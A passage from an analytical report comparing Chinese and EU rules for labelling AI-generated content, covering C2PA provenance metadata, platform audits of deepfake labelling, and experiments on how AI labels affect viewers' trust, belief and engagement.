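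Some governments now require provenance information, which C2PA could only encourage companies to provide. Provenance rules in the European Union and California took effect on 2 August 2026, according to an AI Frontiers essay by an employee of a provenance company. Adobe began attaching C2PA data automatically to AI-generated and AI-edited content that month, and its *Generative AI content transparency* cites new regulations as the reason.

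### TikTok and Douyin

TikTok is the clearest link between C2PA and the Chinese technology industry. TikTok and Douyin share a parent company, ByteDance, and C2PA (2026) announced on 27 July 2026 that TikTok had joined its steering committee. C2PA's news page lists no other steering committee member with a Chinese parent. Other Chinese firms may be members at a lower level, and a company can use the open specification without joining.

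TikTok began using Content Credentials in 2024 to label AI posts made with other companies' tools. It said at the time that files downloaded from TikTok would also carry the credentials, according to MediaPost's *TikTok To Label AI Content Using External Metadata*. In Indicator's first audit, more than a year later, TikTok labelled videos from its own AI tool but none of the other AI videos. By March 2026 it was labelling about a third of the test posts.

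Article 6 of the Labelling Measures requires Douyin to check and label posts. TikTok combines Content Credentials with invisible watermarks and creators' own declarations, and lets users choose how much AI content they see. In July 2026 it was also testing better detection of accounts devoted to AI spam, according to ChannelX's *TikTok expands AI literacy initiatives and joins C2PA Steering Committee* (2026). ByteDance has the engineers to build either system, so the difference probably comes more from the law than from technical ability.

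The available figures do not show whether Douyin labels a larger share of its AI posts than TikTok does. TikTok says it has labelled over 3 billion items. Beijing's internet regulator reported that 68 companies, including Douyin, had labelled 597 billion items when they were generated and more than 800 million during distribution, according to MLex's *Douyin, Weibo among 68 Chinese tech companies adopting dual AI labels* (2026). The 597 billion presumably includes vast numbers of chatbot answers that nobody posted. Neither TikTok's total nor the 68 companies' combined total can be turned into a rate, and Indicator's two audits did not include Douyin.

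The most comparable Chinese evidence is the Southern Metropolis Daily test, in which several platforms labelled every untreated AI picture within ten minutes. That is much better than TikTok's result, but the test used only a few pictures of jewellery.

### Both records in one file

One file can probably carry both a C2PA credential and a Chinese metadata label. TC260's guide puts the "AIGC" entry in ordinary metadata, usually XMP, while C2PA uses a separate container. Both support JPEG, PNG, TIFF and WebP images. This conclusion is based on comparing the formats, and a test file that passed both checks would be stronger evidence.

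GEN-A can make both records work by adding the "AIGC" entry before it signs the file. When the picture reaches PLAT-B, however, Chinese rules require the platform to add its own name and number to the entry. This changes bytes that the C2PA hash normally covers, so the signed record no longer matches the file.

GEN-A could avoid this by leaving the "AIGC" entry outside the hash, but then the C2PA check would not detect a forged entry. The better solution is for PLAT-B to add its own signed manifest after updating the entry. PLAT-B would need C2PA software and a certificate, which Chinese law does not require it to have.

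The meanings of the two records match only partly. C2PA's source type for fully AI-generated content corresponds to `Label` "1", but C2PA has no source type for "2" (may be AI-generated) or "3" (suspected to be AI-generated). The Chinese entry also cannot preserve C2PA's list of edits. GEN-A could copy its Chinese item number into a custom field in the C2PA manifest so that an investigator could match the two records.

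It is legally unclear in China whether a foreign picture with Content Credentials but no "AIGC" entry counts as having an implicit label. A manifest that identifies the picture as AI-generated seems to fit the standard's broad definition of an implicit label, as translated by Geopolitechs. But the standard also prescribes the "AIGC" field, so a platform might treat the manifest only as a trace of generation and label the picture as suspected AI-generated content. That is the weakest of the notices, even though the manifest may be better protected than an "AIGC" entry.

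### Privacy and control

A C2PA manifest may record where and when a photograph was taken and on what device, which could endanger a journalist's source if the wrong person reads it. According to the World Privacy Forum, a research group that has examined the format, C2PA acknowledges in its own study of potential harms that the system could lead to loss of control over personal information and enforced suppression of speech.

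C2PA replies that use is voluntary and that the specification lets people remove some sensitive details. Its guidance describes how software can encrypt C2PA assertions so that only people with a key can read them. The signature usually belongs to a product or company, so a photograph does not have to name the photographer. The World Privacy Forum objects that companies building the products could override these protections. For instance, a phone maker might include the location by default and hide the setting.

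Pressure to sign can also come from viewers. The World Privacy Forum warns that missing C2PA data can lower trust in a file. C2PA says its specifications should not include judgments about whether provenance data is "good" or "bad", but its deployment guidance advises readers to be cautious about content with missing or invalid records. Newsrooms may trust footage of police violence less if the person who filmed it removed the record for safety.

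Another objection is that C2PA decides which certificate authorities are on the trust list. Each steering member appoints a representative to the committee that runs the project, according to a founding document from the Linux Foundation, which hosts C2PA. The largest technology companies therefore have a direct say in whose signatures other people's software treats as trusted.

C2PA says that any company can apply for certification and that products outside the programme can still sign files. By 14 May 2026 it had certified 54 products from 31 companies. More than 120 others had expressed interest, and there was a queue. C2PA has added no new entries since 1 January 2026 to the interim trust list that earlier products used. A small developer waiting for certification can produce intact records, but validators will not mark them as trusted.

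The Chinese system needs no such list because its entries are unsigned, but it gives the state more control over people who publish. Users in China cannot lawfully remove the "AIGC" entry to avoid being traced, whereas creators may publish without a record under C2PA's specification.

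## European Union transparency rules compared with the Chinese rules

Chinese law requires platforms to check each upload for AI metadata and show viewers a notice if they find any. The European Union has no equivalent rule. It splits the subject between the AI Act of 2024, which binds those who make or use AI systems, and the Digital Services Act of 2022 (DSA), which governs online platforms. The AI Act's labelling duties, in Article 50, took effect on 2 August 2026, eleven months after China's Labelling Measures.

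### What Article 50 requires

The AI Act calls a company that develops an AI system and offers it under its own name a "provider". A "deployer" is a person or organisation that uses such a system professionally. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how Article 50 divides the work between them:

- Providers of chatbots and other interactive systems must ensure that people know they are dealing with an AI.
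- Providers of generators must mark text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable way and make the marks detectable.
- Deployers must disclose that a deepfake is AI-generated or manipulated.
- Deployers must do the same for AI text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest.

A further duty concerns systems that read people's emotions or sort them by biometric data. All the duties have exceptions for law enforcement.

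Under the EU rules, a chatbot needs no notice if a reasonably well-informed and observant person would find it obvious that an AI is replying. Chinese platforms show their standing notices even then. When the EU rules do require a notice, it must appear by the start of the conversation, and a clause in the terms of use is not enough.

In the EU, providers need not mark the results of standard editing, or output that does not substantially alter what the user supplied. The European Commission gives sharpening, colour correction and translation as examples. A sharpened photograph could stay unmarked in Europe, while in China the same edit might lead to a confirmed notice. Replacing a face or removing a person in a way that changes the picture's meaning requires a mark. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* lists computer code and very short strings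 of text as outside the marking duty.

The Act defines a deepfake as content that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. The European Commission reads "existing" to include anything that could plausibly exist. Under that reading, the weeping Xiao Hai boys who deceived viewers in China would be deepfakes, even though no such boys exist. A sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower or an elephant driving a car would not be. The CAC's May 2026 examples of unlabelled AI content included videos of dogs cooking, which a European company could probably publish without a visible label.

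Deployers must consider whether children, older people or others with little knowledge of AI are likely to see the content. The disclosure must be noticeable and easy to understand. If people may start watching partway through, a label only at the beginning is not enough, and the deployer should repeat it where possible. The Chinese standard lets a label inside a video disappear after two seconds.

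Satire, fiction and art are subject to a lighter disclosure rule. A film with a digital replica of a dead actor must still disclose the deepfake, but in a way that does not spoil the work. The lighter rule applies only if the work's artistic or satirical character is evident to the audience, and a work that both informs and entertains falls under the ordinary rule. The lighter rule covers an altered picture that plainly mocks a politician's policy, but not a synthetic influencer demonstrating a sponsored product.

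Under the EU rules, a publisher such as a newspaper may leave AI-written text unlabelled if a competent person has reviewed its substance, including the facts, and someone holds editorial responsibility. A spelling check doesn't count as a review. By contrast, the Beijing court that ruled on the false videos about a livestreaming host said users must check the truth of AI material as well as label it.

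The AI Act's widest exclusion covers personal use, so someone who makes a deepfake in a purely personal capacity and posts it on social media has no duty under the Act to disclose it. A person who regularly earns money from such videos counts as a professional, so the exclusion does not apply. Article 10 of China's Labelling Measures requires both people to declare their videos.

### The code, the timetable and the fines

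Article 50 requires machine-readable marks to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as is technically feasible, but does not prescribe a format. The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* gives companies practical instructions. Independent experts drafted the code, and the Commission published it on 10 June 2026. It has one section for providers and another for deployers, and includes an optional EU icon in three variants. The AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, will review the code at least every two years.

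Providers who sign the EU code commit to marking content with digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark. Chinese regulators left digital signatures and watermarks optional. Under the EU code, fingerprinting or logging is optional. IPTC (2026) considers C2PA the only technology that meets the code's metadata requirements.

The unsigned "AIGC" metadata entry that satisfies Chinese law would probably not be enough on its own to satisfy Article 50. The European Commission accepts less robust metadata only in narrow cases, such as a car's navigation system whose output cannot leave the device. A Chinese company offering a video generator in Europe would need a stronger mark, because Article 50 applies to providers wherever they are based.

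By 18 November 2026 the code had 266 signatories, of which 103 had signed the section for providers, according to the European Commission. These included Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not ByteDance or Elon Musk's xAI. A company that does not sign must still obey Article 50 and prove its compliance in another way. Regulators may ask it for more information, and the Commission suggests that it compare its own measures with the code's.

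The EU postponed only one of the labelling duties. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation amending the AI Act, gave providers of generators already on the market before 2 August 2026 until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks. Gleiss Lutz's *Update on AI transparency in advertising* confirms that the amendment is in force. Providers of newer systems had to comply from August, as did deployers. Deepfakes made before August do not need labels retroactively, but a text on a matter of public interest that AI generated in July needs one if it was published in September without human review.

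The guidelines, which do not bind the courts, were also late. The Commission approved their content on 20 July but put off formal adoption until the translations were ready (European Commission, *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission*, 2026). By 5 November, the official download page offered translations and listed the guidelines as adopted (European Commission, *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems*, 2026).

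A company that breaches Article 50 risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized businesses the lower figure applies, so a firm with a turnover of €10 million could pay at most €300,000. National authorities do most of the enforcement, but the AI Office handles some systems, including those that companies build on their own general-purpose models.

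### Platforms and the Digital Services Act

Under the AI Act, a site that only hosts other people's posts is neither a provider nor a deployer. The European Commission "strongly" encourages such sites to preserve marks and help users recognise AI content, but the Act does not require this. A platform becomes a provider if it offers its own image generator, and a deployer if it uses AI in its own advertising. Neither role makes it responsible for labelling what its users upload from elsewhere.

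Platform duties come instead from the DSA, and mainly concern services with more than 45 million average monthly users in the EU. Articles 34 and 35 require these very large platforms to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as harm to elections, public security or fundamental rights. Under Article 35(1)(k), the measures a platform may choose include marking deepfakes prominently and giving users a tool to indicate them. This provision covers any generated or manipulated image, audio or video that falsely appears authentic, including one made without AI.

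Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), a very large platform has to respond to the risk from AI-generated content, but it can argue that another measure, such as removal, works better than labelling. The Commission's 2024 guidelines on elections go further and recommend clear labels that stay on a post when users share it again. The DSA does not specify how accurate a detector must be or what a label should look like.

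Suppose a hobbyist posts a realistic AI video of a flood, with the file's marks intact, on a platform with 20 million European users. The hobbyist has no disclosure duty because the use is personal. The platform has none under the AI Act because it is only a host, and it is too small for Articles 34 and 35 of the Digital Services Act to apply. Viewers may therefore see no label even though everyone has followed these rules. On a Chinese platform, the same file would get a confirmed notice if it had a valid "AIGC" entry, and could still get a possible or suspected notice without one.

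Large platforms' reports suggest that they seldom choose to label synthetic media. *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (Sekwenz, 2026) examined a public database in which platforms record their moderation decisions under the DSA. From September 2023 to April 2026, it listed about 153 million decisions on content tagged as synthetic media. Nearly 130 million were removals, 19 million were demotions, which reduce a post's reach, and only 1.42 million, or 0.9%, were labels. These figures are a less reliable guide to what viewers see than to what platforms report, because platforms may label many posts without reporting it. Platforms may also have removed some synthetic videos because they were fraudulent or pornographic.

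### The September 2026 audit

*Drowning in AI Slop* tested what Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube label in practice. These are the largest social media platforms in the EU from four different companies.

Because no guidance defines exactly which posts platforms should label under the DSA, the researchers used the Commission's reading of "deepfake" in the AI Act, where the wording is almost the same. They turned it into questions that a person could answer about a post, asking whether someone had generated the picture or altered it beyond standard editing, whether it realistically showed people, objects, places or events that could exist, and whether it would falsely appear authentic to a viewer with little digital experience who watched it once at normal speed.

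They ignored visible watermarks and captions when answering, and recorded them separately. Otherwise a clearly marked fake might not have counted as a deepfake, and the audit would have left out some of the successful labelling it was meant to measure.

In late August the researchers searched each platform from new accounts. They used fifteen search terms on subjects with systemic risks, such as "war", "migrants" and "trump", and five on AI, such as "deepfake". After removing duplicates and unsuitable posts, they had 10,722 images and videos. Three of the researchers examined a random subsample of 500, 125 from each platform.

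The researchers judged 177 of the 500 posts to be at least partly generated or manipulated, and 75 of those to be deepfakes. Of the 43 deepfakes found through risk-related searches, only 14 (33%) had a label from the platform's own labelling system. The paper's abstract calls these labels "platform-applied", but the count includes labels that creators added themselves. The median for all deepfakes with a view count was 160,000 views.

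The sample included only 43 deepfakes, so the true rate could be anywhere between about 20% and 48% from sampling error alone. The rate also depends on the researchers' judgement. Pairs of researchers agreed on whether a post was a deepfake in 84% of cases before discussing their differences. They counted a post as generated or manipulated only if they saw clear signs, so they probably missed the most convincing fakes. Five posts they had judged genuine or unclear had an AI label.

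A separate experiment on 21 September avoided this difficulty by using files of known origin. The researchers made 17 images and videos of a person walking down a street with ten popular generators, uploaded them without a declaration and waited 24 hours. The platforms labelled 36 of 59 uploads, or 61%. The last column below comes from the large sample:

| Platform | Detection methods it discloses | Test uploads labelled | Posts from risk searches with a label |
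|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | Signals from Meta's AI tools and industry-standard marks | 14 of 17 | 19% |
| TikTok | Signals from its own AI effects and C2PA data | 10 of 17 | 11% |
| X | None | 7 of 17 | 1% |
| YouTube | Signals from its own AI tools, C2PA data and an internal detector | 5 of 8 | 5% |

Nobody knows how many of those posts were AI-generated, so the last column is not a success rate. X's 1% could mean that it had fewer AI posts or that it missed more of them. X's result in the upload test is better evidence that its detection is weak, because every file in that test was synthetic.

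Fifteen of the 17 files contained machine-readable signals, so missing signals explain few of the labelling failures. TikTok did not label either of OpenAI's files, although both had Content Credentials. Files from Kling AI, a generator made by the Chinese company Kuaishou, had an "AIGC" entry with `Label` "1", and platforms labelled one of seven uploads. Files from another generator, HappyHorse, had the same kind of entry, and platforms labelled three of four. European platforms have no duty to read the Chinese format, and the results suggest that most don't read it consistently.

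The researchers also downloaded the posts again and found that the platforms had stripped most of the original signals. Only TikTok consistently wrote its own AI label into the file, which is similar to what Article 6 of the Labelling Measures requires. Platforms' labels can also be hard to find. In the large sample, 40% of Instagram's AI labels appeared only in the post's description, which takes one or two clicks to open.

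These tests took place during the transition period for existing generators, so repeating them in 2027 would test Article 50 more fairly. They also used one account and a small set of files.

The checks of Chinese platforms by OCPL, ChinaTalk and Southern Metropolis Daily did not use comparable samples, so they provide no rate to compare with the 33% or the 61%. Copying the European upload test in China would breach the duty to declare AI content. These figures therefore do not show whether the stricter Chinese duty leads to more labels on the posts people see.

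### The rules side by side

| Question | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Who has duties? | Generation services, distribution platforms, app stores and users | Providers, professional deployers and, under the DSA, very large platforms |
| What triggers a visible label? | Generated output that might mislead; on platforms, metadata, a declaration or detected traces | A deepfake, or public-interest text without human review and editorial responsibility |
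| What must the visible mark look like? | Prescribed words, with minimum sizes for images and video | Any clear and distinguishable form; the EU icon is optional |
| What hidden mark is necessary? | An "AIGC" metadata entry; signatures and watermarks are optional | A robust, detectable mark; the code calls for signed metadata and a watermark |
| How do the rules treat satire and art? | No exception in the Labelling Measures | Lighter disclosure if the satirical or artistic character is evident |
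| What must private users do? | Declare AI content | Nothing under Article 50 if the use is purely personal |
| What are the penalties? | None in the Measures; authorities rely on other laws | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover under the AI Act; up to 6% under the DSA |
| How can people complain or appeal? | No procedure in the Measures; Tang had to sue | Complaints to authorities about breaches of Article 50; complaints to platforms about restrictions on posts |

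The last row does not show the difficulty Europeans may have in challenging a label. Under the DSA, a user can challenge a removal or a demotion through the platform's complaints procedure. It is less clear that a label alone counts as a restriction, although the DSA database lists labels among measures that affect a post's visibility. Sekwenz argues that platforms should explain which part of a post they consider synthetic and let users submit evidence against the label. The Beijing Internet Court reached a similar view in Tang's case, so a Chinese judgment is more specific on this point than the AI Act.

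### Broad duties and freedom of expression

The case for the Chinese approach is that a false picture can do the same harm whoever made it. A private user can start a panic with a fake picture of an earthquake victim as easily as a company can. Exempting both that user and the platform hosting the picture leaves viewers dependent on marks they cannot see. Broad duties also avoid some hard questions. A Chinese platform that finds `Label` "1" does not have to decide whether a flood video is fiction, or whether its satire is evident. The European test requires judgement about each post, and even researchers with a detailed codebook disagreed on one in six posts.

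Defenders of narrower rules can answer that most AI content deceives nobody. A duty to disclose every use of AI would burden people who use it to write jokes, restore old photographs or make cartoons, and some would post nothing rather than risk a penalty. Platforms with broad duties also make more mistakes in total because they judge more posts. Sekwenz cites a study of COVID-19 warnings on TikTok in which 37.3% of the videos examined had a warning despite containing harmless information. An artist whose real drawing is falsely labelled as AI-generated has a similar complaint to the makers of those videos, although the warnings concerned health rather than AI. A politician can also exploit doubt about what is real by dismissing genuine footage as AI-generated.

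Europe's rules give anonymous speakers more protection than China's do. The European Commission states that marks should show how content was made, not who made it, and that providers should not process information about the creator for this purpose. Chinese metadata can help investigators trace a named user. But signed metadata can create privacy risks in Europe too. WITNESS (2026), a human rights group that works with video, told the drafters of the code that data protection law was not enough of a safeguard, because people disagree about what counts as personal data in signed metadata.

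Protecting expression is a good reason to exempt hobbyists and satirists from disclosure, but a weaker reason to let large platforms ignore marks they can read. A short notice beside a satirical video doesn't change the video, reveal its maker or stop anyone from watching it. The EU could require very large platforms to show a notice whenever a file has a valid mark, without adopting China's real-name registration or asking platforms to guess from statistical traces. Since 15 of the 17 test files had readable signals, this requirement could cover much of what popular generators produce. It would miss screenshots and files whose marks someone had removed, and platforms would have to avoid reducing a post's reach merely because it had a notice.

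A satire exception would give creators much less freedom in China than it does in Europe. The Deep Synthesis Provisions prohibit content that harms the nation's image, so the authorities could remove an AI video mocking a Chinese leader whether or not its maker had labelled it.

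## Experiments on what labels do to trust

Regulators in China and Europe both expect people to judge a post better once they know that AI made it. Whether people do so depends on several steps, which the word "trust" runs together. Take a synthetic video of a flooded street with a notice under it. Researchers can measure:

- whether viewers see the notice
- whether they then know that AI made the video
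- whether they believe that the street flooded
- whether they trust the account that posted the video, or the platform

A notice that works at one step can fail at the next. A viewer may know that a video of a flood is synthetic and still believe the flood happened, perhaps rightly, since a news account might use AI to illustrate a real flood. Most experiments measure only one or two of these steps, and some measure none of them and record only what people watch, share or avoid.

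### "Suspected AI" in a mock Douyin feed

Gong, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The paradox of AI content labeling*, tested wording close to the Chinese suspected notice. They recruited paid participants through the survey platform Credamo and showed each of them three short videos. In the first experiment, 371 people used a mock-up of the video site Bilibili. In the second, 389 people used a mock-up of Douyin. A line under the video title read "Content generated by AI" or "Suspected AI, please verify", or the space was blank. Participants then answered questions on seven-point scales. The averages in the Bilibili experiment were:

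| Rating (1 to 7) | No label | "Content generated by AI" | "Suspected AI, please verify" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty about what tool made the video | 1.98 | 5.60 | 3.76 |
| Professionalism and trustworthiness of the source | 4.20 | 4.24 | 4.33 |
| Intention to avoid such content | 3.37 | 3.67 | 4.05 |

The first row shows how sure participants were about how the video was made. This is only a rough measure of whether they knew, because they could be sure and still be wrong. The clear label made them much surer. The second row shows their trust in the account, which hardly changed. That is weak evidence about real creators, because every video came from an invented account with a neutral picture, which gave participants little reason to trust or distrust it. The researchers did not ask whether participants believed what the videos said.

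The main result, in the last row, is that the suspected label raised avoidance by 0.57 standard deviations compared with no label, a medium-sized effect. In the mock Douyin feed, the gap was 0.88 standard deviations, with average avoidance rising from 3.23 to 4.45. The clear label made no statistically significant difference in either experiment, but avoidance was 0.3 points higher with it in the first, so a small effect remains possible.

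Gong and colleagues attribute the avoidance mainly to discomfort. With a clear label, viewers know what they are looking at, but a suspicion leaves them unsure about a realistic video, and scrolling on is the easiest way to escape that discomfort.

The label also included the words "please verify", which Article 6 of the Labelling Measures does not require, so the experiments cannot separate the effect of the suspicion from the effect of being asked to verify. They also measured only stated intentions, and people who say they will avoid such videos may keep watching them.

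In the second experiment, some labels were deliberately wrong. Avoidance averaged 3.96 when the label did not match how the video was made, against 3.31 when it did. Participants could mostly tell that something was wrong, which may be harder on a real feed. Still, the result suggests that wrongly flagging a video puts off viewers as well as annoying its creator.

### What Chinese platform data can show

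Viewing records show what people watched rather than what they said they would watch, but they make it harder to isolate the label's effect. *Scale over Preference* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied the local-business channel of a Chinese video platform with over 400 million daily users. Several of the researchers work at Kuaishou. The study compared 47,288 matched pairs of viewings from April and May 2025, each pairing an AI video with a human-made one. Viewings of AI videos were 7.6 percentage points less likely to pass the platform's minimum watch time and 2.7 points less likely to reach the end.

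The researchers identified AI videos by a metadata label from the platform's own AI tool. They did not compare AI videos with and without a visible notice. Viewers may simply have found the AI videos duller.

The data also end before the Labelling Measures took effect on 1 September 2025. No published study appears to compare viewing on a Chinese platform before and after that date, and there seems to be no representative survey of what Chinese users think of the notices. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) covers attitudes to AI in six countries, but not in China.

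Douyin or Xiaohongshu could fill much of this gap by randomly varying the size or position of a notice and comparing what viewers do, though they cannot lawfully withhold compulsory notices from a control group.

### Seeing the label, and ceasing to see it

Readers have to notice a label before it can affect their trust. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults the same news article with either an agency photograph or a matching AI image. Some of the photographs had a credit and some of the AI images had a label. Participants were poor at recalling afterwards where the picture came from. Average demand for the outlet's newsletter, a practical measure of trust in the publisher, changed little.

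People may read a label and forget it a minute later, so poor recall does not necessarily mean they failed to notice it. Still, the result seems at odds with the high certainty that Gong and colleagues recorded. One likely reason is that their participants had just watched three videos with the same kind of label and then answered questions about how the videos were made. People reading the news or scrolling through Douyin have no reason to pay attention to a label.

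Label fatigue, the tendency to stop noticing a label after seeing it many times, is plausible but still largely a guess. It would affect standing notices most, because the line at the bottom of a chatbot's window never changes. Experiments that show participants three videos or a dozen posts in ten minutes cannot show what happens after six months. Measuring fatigue would require testing the same users repeatedly over weeks.

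### Belief in true items

Early evidence on whether labels make people sceptical only of false items was discouraging. Altay and Gilardi (2024) found that people gave less credit to headlines labelled "AI-generated" even when the headlines were true, partly because readers assumed that AI had done all the work. In Beijing, Li and Yang ran an early experiment on how labels affect the perceived accuracy and sharing of misinformation, reported in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content Labels On Perceived Accuracy* (2024).

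*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports an experiment on a nationally representative sample in Britain, which supports general claims better than the usual samples of paid volunteers. The label again lowered perceived accuracy, with limited effects on other judgements. The researchers warn that compulsory labels could reduce trust in accurate information. They link part of the drop to unfamiliarity with generative AI, so the effect may shrink as people get used to the technology.

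Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, asked about belief more directly. They showed 877 German Instagram users twelve mock posts, six with real news photographs and six with AI-generated or AI-altered images. One group saw no labels. The others saw labels on three of the six AI images, either "AI-generated" or "Misleading". After each post, participants rated whether the pictured event had happened.

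The "AI-generated" label lowered that rating by 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.27 standard deviations. A "misleading" label lowered it by almost exactly the same amount. Viewers seem to have treated a neutral statement about how the image was made as a general warning. The sample was young and well educated, with an average age of 31, so we can infer little from it about the older viewers who went looking for Xiao Hai.

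That reaction is appropriate for a fabricated picture, such as the German test's image of a boxer holding a flag, but not for a true health notice with an AI illustration or a genuine photograph sharpened with AI. The Chinese confirmed notice can appear on all of these, so it probably makes some accurate posts less credible to readers. This is an inference from British and German participants. Gong and colleagues point out that most research on labels uses Western samples and that attitudes to AI differ between cultures, so the effect in China could be weaker or even reversed.

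Labels on AI-generated images also do not flag false claims made without AI. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) notes that one earlier experiment used only misleading AI images, so it could not show how labels affect people's responses to harmless AI images or to false claims made with real photographs.

### Persuasion

People can doubt a source and still accept its argument. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) describes a survey experiment in which 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a public policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and did not tell the rest who wrote it. The messages shifted opinions by an average of 9.74 points, and the label made no significant difference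 to the size of the shift.

This fits with the German result better than it first appears. Learning that a video of a flood is synthetic removes the reason to believe it, because the video is evidence only if the flood happened. The quality of an argument for paying athletes, however, doesn't depend on who wrote it.

The finding matters most for chatbots, which mainly produce text. A user who asks DeepSeek whether a policy is sensible will probably be just as persuaded with "AI-generated" on the screen as without it. Nobody appears to have tested this with a Chinese standing notice, and the American participants read a single message instead of holding a conversation. But chatbot users already know that AI is answering, so the notice gives them even less new information.

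### Posts without a label

When some posts have a warning, people may take a missing warning as a sign that a post is reliable. Psychologists call this the implied truth effect. Pennycook and colleagues demonstrated it in 2020 with fact-checkers' warnings on headlines. The warnings lowered belief in the headlines that had them and raised belief in the other headlines by about a third as much.

Pawelczyk and colleagues found a smaller version of this effect for AI images. Seeing labels on some posts raised belief in the unlabelled ones by 0.019 on the same scale from 0 to 1 (0.057 standard deviations), about a fifth of the direct effect. The rise was clearest for real photographs (0.024), where more belief is a benefit. For unlabelled AI images it was 0.011, which could be due to chance, and the researchers say the study was too small to show whether the two rises really differ.

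A small effect can matter if most AI posts have no label. The table applies the German estimates to all the AI posts in a feed, using the overall figure of 0.019 for the unlabelled ones. It assumes that the effect is the same size however many labels people see, which is doubtful.

| AI posts with a label | Change due to labelled posts | Change due to unlabelled posts | Average change in belief |
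|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.009 | +0.017 | +0.008 |
| 33% | −0.030 | +0.013 | −0.017 |
| 90% | −0.082 | +0.002 | −0.080 |

On these figures, labelling would make people believe AI images slightly more on average if coverage were below about 17%. With the lower estimate of 0.011, the break-even point falls to about 11%. The 33% in the second row matches the labelling rate for deepfakes in *Drowning in AI Slop*, and at that level labels would still reduce average belief in AI images. But a forger who strips the label would still benefit, because people believe unlabelled images slightly more when other images are labelled.

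The effect could be larger in China, because viewers who know that the law requires notices have more reason to draw conclusions from a missing one. No experiment seems to have tested this. The problem does not arise inside a chatbot, where a standing notice covers every answer, but it can return when people paste those answers into posts.

### Applying the results to the Chinese notices

Small changes in a label's wording alter what people think it means. According to *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, participants in an earlier study correctly linked "AI Generated" with AI content but took "Deepfake" and "Manipulated" to mean that someone intended to mislead. Pawelczyk and colleagues cite American results in which "AI-generated" lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations and "Manipulated" by 0.27. They found no such gap between their own two labels, possibly because one of them,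 "Misleading", is milder than "Manipulated".

For the three Chinese notices, the evidence is uneven:

| Notice | Closest wording tested | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed: "AI-generated" | The same words, in China and elsewhere | People know AI made the post; little extra avoidance; lower belief in Western tests |
| Possible: "may be AI-generated" | None found | By inference, some of the avoidance that "suspected" causes |
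| Suspected: "suspected AI-generated" | "Suspected AI, please verify", in China | Less certainty and more avoidance |

The lack of a test for "may be", in the middle row, is the most awkward gap. If "may be" affects viewers the same way as "suspected", the law puts an off-putting notice on videos whose uploaders told the truth, which Douyin's more definite wording avoids. Viewers may also take "may be" as doubt about the video rather than about the platform's evidence. *An Economic Experimental Study on the Impact of AI Tags* (2026), a trial that Hunan University registered in January, compares several types of AI label and may help fill this gap.

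A vague notice has an advantage for detector results. Viewers in the Chinese experiments were less certain when they saw "suspected", which is appropriate when the detector may be wrong. But they also wanted to avoid the video, whether or not AI had made it.

The size of a label also affects belief, at least for fact-checking labels. In Pennycook's second experiment, larger and more noticeable warnings lowered belief in the headlines that carried them further, and raised belief in the other headlines further. The small, semi-transparent line that Xiong describes on Douyin would therefore probably have less effect than a label in a mock-up that participants have time to read. A larger line should lower belief in labelled fakes further, but it would also raise belief in unlabelled fakes more.

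*Unspectacular Feed* (2026), which reviews this research, reports that long disclosures on news articles, covering AI use and human oversight, led more people to check sources. They also reduced trust and subscriptions, even though participants had said they preferred the detail. The same review finds that simply stating that a post is AI-generated does little to stop people sharing it, and that labels warning of possible harm work better. None of the three Chinese notices includes such a warning.

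### What a label costs the creator

Creators care more about audience engagement than about whether viewers believe their content. In *Made with AI* (2024), Carney, Riveros and Tully compared TikTok posts from before and after the platform made disclosure compulsory. The data covered 1,135,817 posts from 8,650 accounts, according to Science Says' *“Made with AI” gets lower engagement*. In a later version with eight preregistered experiments, they conclude that disclosure reduces engagement because viewers feel less connected to the creator, partly because they think the creator made less effort. They reject the explanations that viewers expect poor quality or dislike AI in general. They also find that a disclosure that signals effort reduces the drop in engagement.

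Schilke and Reimann ran 13 experiments, summarised in *Unspectacular Feed*, that measured trust in the person making the disclosure. Disclosing AI use lowered trust, even when the disclosure was compulsory. Creators in China therefore can't count on viewers to excuse a notice just because the law requires it.

Some results conflict with these. *The Impact of AIGC Disclosure Policy on Video Consumption and User Engagement* (Li, Dang and colleagues, 2025) found that plays and likes for AI videos fell after an unnamed platform introduced a disclosure policy, but labelled AI videos did better than unlabelled ones. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025), an audit of TikTok and Instagram, found no significant difference in engagement between labelled and unlabelled AI videos on TikTok. The Decision Lab's *This Video Was Made by AI* describes a short-video study in which disclosure raised engagement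 even though viewers thought the videos were worse.

The first two of these compare videos by different people. Creators who declare AI use may also put more work into their videos, and Li and colleagues call their findings preliminary. Only an experiment that assigns the label at random can show how the same video would do with and without it, which is what a creator deciding whether to tick the box wants to know. This is a reason to give more weight to Carney's results. The size of the loss on Douyin or Xiaohongshu is still unknown.

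Spotify and YouTube have both said that they do not demote work for disclosing AI use, according to *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026). But recommendation systems respond to what people watch, so if a notice makes people scroll past a video, it can lose reach without any rule against it. On the Chinese platform that Shi and colleagues studied, AI videos received less exposure than matched human-made ones, and their exposure fell further when viewers' relative preference for them weakened. AI creators made up for weaker interest by posting more, and ended up with about as many total views as their human counterparts. Losing views to a label is therefore easier to make up for someone who posts 50 AI videos a day than for an artist who spends a week on one.

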